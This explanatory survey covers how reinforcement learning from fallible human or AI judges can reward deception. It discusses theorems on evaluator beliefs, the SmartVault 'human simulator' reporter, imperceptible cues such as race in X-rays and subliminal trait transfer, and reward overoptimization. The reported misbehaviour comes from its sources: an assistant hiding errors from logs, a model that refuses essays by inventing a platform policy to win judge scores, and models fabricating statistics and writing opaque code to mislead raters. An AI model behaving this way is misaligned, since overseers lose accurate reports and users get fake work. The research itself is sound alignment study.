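An evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would get the average right even without looking at any logs. She would know that this assistant always discards errors, so she would not take a log without errors as evidence that none occurred. Real evaluators can learn some of this from experience, but training keeps changing the policy they are learning about. They can also be wrong about what the model will be able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes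 a labeller who prefers the first part of an ambitious route because she wrongly expects the trained agent to complete it well. Training on that preference can produce a worse policy than training on a preference for the modest route.

These theorems are about optimal policies and assume an evaluator who averages over every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't do this, but they regard the assumption of rational choice as generous to RLHF and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. That is plausible for an evaluator who is careless as well as uninformed, but it isn't part of the proof. The theorem also doesn't estimate the size of the loss, which depends on what the evaluator can't see and how easily the model can exploit it.

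### Modelling what the supervisor believes

A developer who knew what the evaluator believed could use those beliefs to interpret her feedback. People approved of the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object because they thought it was really grasping it. A learning algorithm that accounted for this could reward real grasping from then on.

Lang and colleagues worked out how much this can achieve if the developer knows B exactly and has unlimited comparisons. Two versions of R* still produce identical feedback if, for every observation, they have the same average under the evaluator's beliefs (ignoring a constant added to every value, which never changes which policy is best). They call this remaining uncertainty about R* the ambiguity.

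The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and the evaluator values both cases at 11. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her feedback is equally consistent with values of 111 for success with suppression and −89 for success without it, because these also average to 11. A developer who learned the second pair would train the assistant to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator. In the NumPy example, by contrast, the feedback determines R* up to a constant.

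In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. It failed in a CUDA case with the ambiguity just described, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success in another CUDA case to luck, because the feedback there was also ambiguous. They also proved that without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. However, the simulations gave the algorithm the evaluator's beliefs, and nobody can write down a real person's beliefs about every possible course of events on a computer.

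Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the approach more realistic by assuming that people think in terms of features. A reviewer of computer code might care about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code works. Her rating is the sum, over all features, of the value she places on each one multiplied by how strongly she believes it is present. The true value is the same sum calculated with the features that are actually present instead of her beliefs about them.

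In one coding example, a reviewer misses a vulnerability in a code block that works. If she never notices a vulnerability in any of the blocks she rates, her ratings don't depend on how much she minds vulnerabilities. A learning algorithm could then infer that she likes them, and this would be consistent with her feedback.

Suppose the reviewer also rates a block in which she does notice a vulnerability. She gives it −3, and she gives 5 to the earlier block, which she believes is identical except that it is secure. The difference shows that a vulnerability lowers her rating by 8 points. Because the earlier block really had the same features as the new one, the developer can correct its rating from 5 to −3 without the reviewer having to find the vulnerability she missed. More generally, feedback determines the true reward if every combination of features that can really occur can be reconstructed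 by adding and subtracting the combinations the reviewer believes she sees.

This result is useful for flaws that people sometimes catch. But it requires the developer to know which features the reviewer believed were there and which really were. For an opaque cue, finding out which features are really there is the original problem. For example, people could say how bad a leak of customer data would be without being able to tell which programs will cause one.

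Lang and Forré propose using a large AI model's internal features. The developer wouldn't need the reviewer's own list of features, as long as the model's features could express everything on it, along with her mistaken beliefs. They call this covering the reviewer's belief model. A richer set of features makes covering easier but leaves more room for ambiguity, so the developer needs more varied feedback or additional assumptions. The proposal is preliminary, and they haven't tested it on a real model.

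The learning algorithm can also lack information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies an algorithm that must infer hidden facts, such as a user's intentions, from what it observes. The paper's bound on the algorithm's error in learning the reward has two parts. The first shrinks as people supply more comparisons. The second comes from the algorithm's inaccurate model of the situation, and more comparisons don't reduce it, just as they don't correct a mistaken judge.

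### The SmartVault

If people can't tell which features an output really has, they might ask the model. In a 2021 Alignment Research Center report, Christiano and colleagues examine whether they could train a model to answer truthfully, using the example of a fictional building called the SmartVault. The SmartVault protects a diamond and has so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI can operate it. A model called the predictor forecasts the video that would follow each action, and the AI searches for actions whose forecast videos look good. This search might pick an action that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. The predictor would then seem to have latent knowledge that the diamond is gone.

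The developer adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developer trains the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, perhaps ones where a weaker AI operates the vault and its attempts at tampering are obvious. The developer hopes the reporter will also answer correctly in cases that people can't judge.

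Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's internal representation of the situation and puts it into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. If the diamond is gone but the video looks fine, the simulator reports that the diamond is still in the vault, while the translator reports that it isn't.

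When people label every training case correctly, the translator and the simulator give the same answers and receive the same score, so training does not favor the translator. If the labels contain mistakes, training favors the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 50 of them wrong. A perfect simulator reproduces those errors and scores 50 cases higher than a perfect translator, whose correct answers are marked wrong.

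This doesn't prove that training will produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that the reporter would generalise honestly, since the predictor has already modelled the situation. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal once they can describe a consistent scenario in which it fails. They worry that a method that works on today's models might stop working on more capable ones before anyone has a replacement.

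### Labels from someone who knows more

An obvious remedy is to include training cases where the observer is wrong and someone else knows the truth. A person could operate the SmartVault, tamper with it in a way that would fool an observer, and then label the case herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets the answer wrong, and the translator gets it right.

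But a third reporter would also match the operator's labels by imitating an ideally thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would still fail if the AI used a physical effect in the camera's transistors that no person understands. The labels make the imitated person more careful but don't extend what people can understand.

The developer could then use AI assistants to teach people more science, so that they can label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and effective. Even then, teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did. They compare this to a future version of AlphaFold, where a model that predicts how proteins fold could take much less computation to train than one that explains to people why a particular protein folds as it does. A reporter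 could again imitate the best-informed people the developer has the resources to train, and fail on anything those people don't know.

People could instead adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best, even if no scientist would have found it. That picture may not contain anything they recognise as a diamond or a robber, in which case they couldn't use it to label the answers. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data is not enough in the worst case, and then look for ways to make training produce the translator rather than the other reporter when both fit the data.

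Each remedy still makes the set of undetected failures smaller. An operator who labels her own tricks helps a developer catch the kinds of tampering that people could in principle understand. The counterexamples are most serious for systems that learn a great deal that people can't learn.

### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into theorems. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, whose arrows show what affects what and which facts each party can see when it makes a decision. In their running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can't base the reward on it. But sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it.

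An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report makes an honest decision that isn't truthful. A paranoid referee can have all the information he needs and still be honestly wrong, because he believes that his reliable linesmen have taken bribes.

Their positive result is that an AI's honest answers and truthful answers are the same if the AI is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, because its best guess is then always correct. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which states that an agent that performs nearly optimally under every change to its environment must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of it. Once that model assigns the correct answer a probability above one half, that answer is also the AI's best guess. The result holds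 for almost all environments in which the AI's answers affect nothing except its reward.

Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers, without looking inside the AI. This can work even if the AI lacks information. For example, if an infallible video review later checks every decision, a referee who wants to be right should always make the call he thinks is most likely correct.

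Friedl and colleagues consider a reviewer who makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, so the AI's best guess about the reviewer's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Random mistakes don't cause this difference as long as the correct verdict remains the most likely one. If the two guesses differ during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward gives the reviewer's answer. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

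The proof is short because the agent is rewarded for matching the reviewer. It applies only to exactly optimal agents, which no real system is. If the reviewer's predictable mistakes are rare, an honest agent loses very little reward, and training may never push it away from honesty. Still, the incentive favors matching those mistakes over being honest, and it grows with their number.

The main theorem of Friedl and colleagues assumes that the feedback during training contains no mistakes. Suppose an AI learns to say whether pieces of code are correct from an engineer's labels, which are all accurate. Outside the training data, there is code with a subtle fault that the engineer would miss. An agent that aims to say whether the code is correct gives the same answers throughout training as an evaluation simulator, which aims to say what the engineer would say, so both are optimal. If the training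 method is indifferent between agents that are optimal on the training data, it may produce the evaluation simulator. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no method that gives feedback only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback during training.

### What the theorem leaves open

The title of their paper is stronger than this theorem. The theorem rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest agent, but it contains no probabilities. It would hold whether training produced an honest agent 999 times in 1,000 or only once. It would also hold even if the AI never met the only case that fools the engineer. Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what the developers know: a method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If the developers learned that training strongly favours one agent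 over the other, the theorem's premise would no longer hold, even if the feedback stayed the same.

Ordinary machine learning has a similar gap. If every cow in a set of photographs stands in a field, a program that learns to recognise fields will look the same on those photographs as one that recognises cows. Developers often accept this risk, and they can reduce it by adding photographs of cows on beaches. The evaluation simulator is harder to deal with because the same remedy requires cases where the developer knows the reviewer is wrong. More labels from the same reviewer don't help, since a perfect simulation of that reviewer will always agree with them. To tell the two agents apart, the developer needs the truth from another source, such as an engineer who planted the fault in the code.

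We also don't know which agent is easier for training to find. The translator can use an answer that the predictor has already worked out, whereas the simulator has to model how people reason. But a model trained on a lot of human writing may already be good at predicting what people would say. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two agents because both are optimal. Which one is easier to find probably depends on the model, the question and the data.

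The theorem covers methods that use only the model's behaviour. It doesn't apply to methods that use the model's internal computation, such as training a probe on its activations or penalising reporters that seem to be calculating a person's opinion. This doesn't show that those methods work. A probe trained on human labels also has to separate what is true from what people believe, and on easy cases the two are the same.

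Friedl and colleagues make some assumptions that favour the developer. They assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so the AI's picture of the world can't lack anything corresponding to "diamond", and that every question refers clearly to one of these variables. Dropping these assumptions would make it harder even to define an honest answer, so the impossibility of a guarantee comes from a different assumption, that the evaluator makes mistakes somewhere outside the training data. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to questions that people can always check, such as whether one number divides another.

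## Experiments on cues that people cannot perceive

The theorems assume that a model can pick up information that its supervisor can't. Researchers have found such information in medical images, ordinary photographs and lists of numbers, and have spent several years working out what it consists of.

### Recorded race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On chest X-rays from three large American collections, the models identified Black patients with AUCs between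 0.94 and 0.99. On collections the models had not trained on, AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 across Asian, Black and white patients. The comparison with people is less formal, since it rests on radiologists' general belief.

The researchers then looked for a visible explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. On X-rays with no abnormal finding, the image models still scored between 0.91 and 0.95, depending on the group. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, left the score at 0.96 for Black patients. In most cases the models did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. They could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

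In one control, the researchers trained a model on data in which diseases were equally common in each group, and its AUC fell to 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the other controls suggest, although balancing a dataset can mean discarding much of it, which could also lower the AUC.

Later work has explained part of the signal. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a study that identified race from a greyscale histogram, which counts the pixels of each shade and ignores shapes. A researcher could therefore find some of the cue by counting pixels, even though a radiologist looking at the picture could not see it. Another study they cite found that technical settings, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken, contribute a great deal. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race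 bias* located most of the signal outside the heart, in fat under the skin and in image artefacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound at more than one institution, but predicted race less accurately and mainly through known confounders.

Models can recover social facts other than race from an X-ray. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) predicted whether patients had public or private insurance. They used only X-rays without abnormal findings, and only patients under 65, because older Americans get public insurance automatically. The best model reached an AUC of 0.70. With randomly assigned labels it scored 0.51, and the best prediction from age, race and sex without the image scored 0.59. Training on white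 patients alone barely changed the result. An AUC of 0.70 is well above chance but too low to classify individuals reliably. The signal might come from the effects of poverty on the body or from differences in how clinics take X-rays, and the experiments can't fully separate these.

### Detecting a cue and relying on it

*Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Gichoya and colleagues, warned that if a model used race to misclassify all Black patients, radiologists could not detect this from the same images. But a model that can learn to predict race doesn't necessarily use race when diagnosing disease.

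Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers built on general-purpose image models rely on patient characteristics, in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. Such a model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier can use to predict findings such as pneumonia. The researchers worked out which part of the list predicted a given characteristic, subtracted it, and retrained the classifier. If the classifier had relied on that characteristic, its accuracy should fall.

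| Attribute | AUC for detecting the attribute | Average loss of AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of these to detect and by far the most important to the predictions. Across 24 attributes, the strength of an attribute's association with a finding in the patients' records explained about half of the variation in reliance on the attribute, while how easily it could be detected explained much less.

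The subtraction removes only the linear part of the signal, and a small neural network could still recover race from what was left, with an AUC of 0.91. The classifiers might therefore have used race in ways this test missed, though a non-linear version of the test on five attributes ranked those attributes in the same order. The test also doesn't show that the models are unbiased. Their accuracy differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, far more than it dropped when race was removed. Kim and colleagues link that gap to how common each finding is in each group.

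Sutariya and Petersen trained ordinary disease classifiers and found that they retained little information about race, with an AUC of about 0.64 for predicting it. On an outside collection, cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely worsened diagnosis.

### Patterns in photographs that mean nothing to people

An image classifier can mislabel a picture after someone changes it too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the change often exploits a pattern that predicts what is in a picture. Many researchers had previously regarded such errors as a kind of malfunction.

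"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature f as any number computed from an image x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is positive, where E is the average over images. It is robust if the average stays positive after the worst small change anyone could make to each image. Suppose cats are labelled +1 and dogs −1, and a faint texture gives the correct label for 90% of each and the opposite label for the rest. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an invisible change can reverse the texture in any picture, the worst-case average is −1, so the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour ears or tails over such a texture.

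To test whether such features exist, the researchers took, for example, a photograph of a dog, altered it imperceptibly until a trained classifier identified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole dataset, trained a new classifier on the altered pictures, whose labels looked wrong to any person, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained normally.

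Because some visible information might have leaked into the new labels, the researchers ran a second version in which they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, labeling all dogs as cats, for example. A classifier that learned from visible features would label real dogs as cats and score below chance. The classifier they trained was right 43.7% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it learned from the invisible patterns. Networks of other designs also learned from these images, so the patterns were not specific to the network that helped create them.

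People may have some sensitivity to patterns of this kind. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. But a supervisor would normally have to notice unprompted that an image had changed, which is harder than choosing from a set of labels.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that rely on predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which instead exploit blind spots in one particular network. The 2019 theory therefore explains only some adversarial examples, but the relabelling experiment still shows that classifiers can learn from patterns people don't see. When Ilyas and colleagues filtered those patterns out of the training data, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on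 ordinary photographs. This tradeoff is a small, measurable version of Christiano's choice about the particle accelerator.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran similar experiments on openly available models, including Alibaba's Qwen. For example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved wolves and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program removed any continuation containing anything other than numbers and separators. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked about its favourite animal, the student named the wolf in up to 50.4% of its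 answers, compared with 8.9% before training.

A person can read every number in that dataset and still be unable to tell that it came from a model with a preference for wolves. Expertise in wolves or arithmetic wouldn't help, because the numbers aren't evidence about either.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for how a student model can pick up a preference from numbers written by a teacher model. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activations in a fairly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student can predict those numbers better if it learns a similar shift, which also changes what it says about animals. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, the preference almost stopped spreading. When they added the shift without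 the instruction, the preference spread. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no special preference showed hardly any of the shift, so training on numbers is not enough to produce it.

This also helps to explain why the effect is weak between different models. They represent concepts differently, so a shift that helps one model predict its own numbers can make another model worse at predicting those numbers. Transfer between models is still possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions, according to work cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). The data don't have to be numbers either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher paraphrased ordinary text, and filters removed any sign of its favourite animal. Two of five preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. No people checked the paraphrases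 for subtle hints, so this result is less secure than the one with numbers.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a training method that leaves the original model fixed and learns a small addition to it. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. After training with a prompt that named ChatGPT, one student chose the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt.

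Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of the training method. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with this kind of training, but they treat it as a case of something more general, since students learned even random shifts from their teachers. The disagreement matters more for estimating how often traits spread by accident than for whether an unreadable cue can change a model's behaviour, which both groups observed. The effect's fragility suggests that accidental spread is less common than the first reports implied, but it doesn't make the cue easier to catch. Someone who tested the wolf-loving student only under the default prompt would have found nothing unusual. Traits can also persist beyond the first student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student became the next one's teacher, and traits that reached the first student faded only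 slowly.

### Evidence in one task and a shortcut in another

Some opaque cues could save lives. *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* used recordings of the heart's electrical activity from a Swedish region, linked to death certificates. Its model found high-risk patients whom doctors had overlooked, and the result held in data from three continents. The researchers locked away 40% of the Swedish patients' data until a journal had provisionally accepted the paper, so they are unlikely to have tuned the model to it. The review *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* describes another model that predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.85 among patients whose recordings had been read as normal.

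Other cues only seem to be about the patient. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that appeared to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of the patients at one have pneumonia, compared with 2% at the other. A model that predicts pneumonia only from the hospital has an AUC of 0.76 on the combined data, but 0.5 within either hospital, which is the same as guessing.

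The hospital is good evidence for an official deciding where to send antibiotics. But a doctor deciding whether a patient has pneumonia already knows which hospital she is in, so the cue adds no information. If the model is used at a third hospital whose images happen to resemble the first one's, the cue will mislead her.

Testing at another hospital would expose this shortcut, but not every shortcut. Models that detect race from chest X-rays lost only a little accuracy at new hospitals. If doctors everywhere tended to miss a disease in patients of one race, a model could use race to predict the doctors' diagnoses accurately at every hospital, and it would miss the disease in the same patients. Race would then predict the recorded diagnosis, which is the proxy, but would be a poor guide to the disease itself.

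The choice of training target can matter more than whether anyone understands the cue. Death certificates, for example, record deaths whether or not doctors predicted them, so a model trained on these records can learn from cues that doctors miss. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions a similar case, in which a network learned to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients experienced. This offered a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain.

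### When approval would reward the cue

None of these models learned from human approval. The X-ray models learned to predict race because their labels recorded it, and the student models picked up a preference for wolves by imitating a teacher. A supervisor's mistakes played no part in the training, so the experiments don't show whether training on approval leads a model to exploit cues that the supervisor can't see.

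For that to happen, the cue would have to help the model predict where the supervisor goes wrong. Suppose a model drafts X-ray reports for two hospitals. Doctors at the first compare each draft with a later CT scan, while doctors at the second approve whatever reads well. If the model can tell from an X-ray's shading which hospital it came from, it could earn the most approval by reading the X-rays carefully for the first hospital and writing polished guesses for the second.

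The pneumonia models make it credible that a model could tell the hospitals apart, but they don't show that training would find and reinforce the two-faced policy. Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would, because their classifiers barely used several cues that were easy to detect. Those cues had little to do with the findings being predicted, though, and the classifiers relied more on cues that were more strongly associated with the findings. If approval training works similarly, the cues to worry about are those that closely track a supervisor's mistakes. To test this, an experimenter needs a judge who makes known mistakes, a model trained on that judge's approval, and a separate record of the right answers.

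## Experiments that train models on fallible judges

These experiments train a model on the approval of a judge who makes mistakes, and keep a more reliable measure of quality out of the training. This measure might be a hidden game score, a large set of tests for a program, or the verdict of people who had plenty of time. Researchers compare both measures before and after training to see whether quality rose along with approval.

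Better work should win more approval, so a rise in approval is not a bad sign by itself. The important measures are the change in approval relative to correctness and the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong work that the judge approves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right both before and after training, and the judge approves 45 of the right ones each time. If the judge approves 20 of the wrong answers before training and 35 afterwards, approval rises from 65% to 80% and the false-positive rate from 40% to 70%, while correctness stays at 50%.

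### A hand in front of the camera

Christiano and colleagues could compare approval with quality in 2017 because Atari games and simulated robotics tasks come with scores, which they hid from the program during training. Approval and quality mostly matched. The program learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, and on some of them it did better than a program trained on the score itself.

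The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object comes from the same project. A short clip in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) shows the hand hovering between the camera and the object. This is an anecdote, with no count of how often it happened or how many judgements rewarded it. It is useful because real people gave the feedback and nobody designed the task to trick them. The researchers had noticed what the evaluators were missing, so they could fix the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene that let the evaluators judge depth.

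### Optimising a learned reward too far

Measuring the gap precisely takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the true reward. This model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

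They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the starting model, using the square root of a standard quantity called the KL divergence. With d for this distance, the true reward followed

R*(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

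R*(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the improvement is lost. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, so the evidence for it goes beyond the data used to choose it.

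Larger reward models and more data raised the peak true reward, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early and didn't increase the true reward available at a given distance from that model.

Random error alone would not explain the fall in true quality. If the learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, each point gained on the learned score brings half a point of true reward on average. True reward then rises more slowly than the learned score, but it still rises. For true quality to fall, the reward model's errors must be worse among the unusual answers that optimisation finds, or depend on features that the language model can readily produce.

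Some methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted them well too, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

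σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that optimisation amounts to picking the best of many candidates, and the data can only help to pick among answers it contains information about. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has no more information to use.

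Experiments on the role of data used a true-reward model with 70 billion parameters, learned reward models with up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%. The same pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train that model.

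Both studies treat the large model's labels as correct by definition, apart from the random noise that Aouad and colleagues added. The errors come from the smaller reward model trained on those labels. The results therefore show what happens when a reward model imperfectly copies a sound judge, and they probably understate the problem when the judge is also wrong.

### AI judges that newer models learn to fool

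Developers increasingly use language models as judges, including some that write out their reasoning before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason first remain more reliable than those that don't when other models are trained on their scores. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the reliable judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the smaller judges' scores, and had gpt-oss-120b score the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

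Training with small judges that gave a score straight away produced the same pattern as in 2022. Most of the trained models eventually received almost the maximum score from the judge they trained on, while the large judge's score rose and then dropped. Bigger training judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but even one with 14 billion parameters did not prevent the drop. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either.

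The large judge's scores rose along with the reasoning judges' scores, but one model earned its high scores with a trick, so the rise did not show that the reasoning judges had solved the problem. When asked for an essay on the habits a person should change to be successful, the model refused, invented a platform policy that forbade such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The large judge still gave such outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick.

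The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. A held-back judge is a poor check on the training judge if both have the same weakness. The judges here may have shared one, since the reasoning judges had learned from the large judge's reasoning. When the researchers left out that step, the large judge's scores no longer rose along with the training judge's.

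Accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict how well a judge would work in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers immediately, using written criteria, agreed slightly more with the large judge than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet the models trained on it still showed the drop. Training produces answers unlike those in the test set, so a judge that does well on the test can still misjudge them.

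People can see much of what fools AI judges. They would notice at once, for example, that a refusal is not an essay. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied image generators trained on their own judgments of their pictures. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, human raters saw that the pictures had become less faithful to the prompts. Some flaws only show up in use. *CogEvol* (2026), on AI-generated educational web pages, describes pages that loaded without errors and looked complete but did nothing when a user tried to interact with them. Anyone rating those pages from a screenshot would have approved of them.

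### When people judge the outputs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained on imperfect feedback gets better at misleading people. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a competition problem.

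No one rated outputs during the reinforcement learning. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. This imitated human raters fairly well, correlating with their verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another.

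Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. Training barely changed the correctness of the outputs in any of the three set-ups.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
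|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first set-up, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

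Both the original model and the trained model invented evidence for their answers, but the trained model did so more convincingly. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on running tests. One of these programs passed four tests that a rater had written, which left the rater certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test and passed none of the full set, so training had improved the program a little but made its remaining faults much harder to find.

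As a control, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness. These models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Since the training procedure was otherwise the same, this points to the flawed reward as the cause.

### The missing stories

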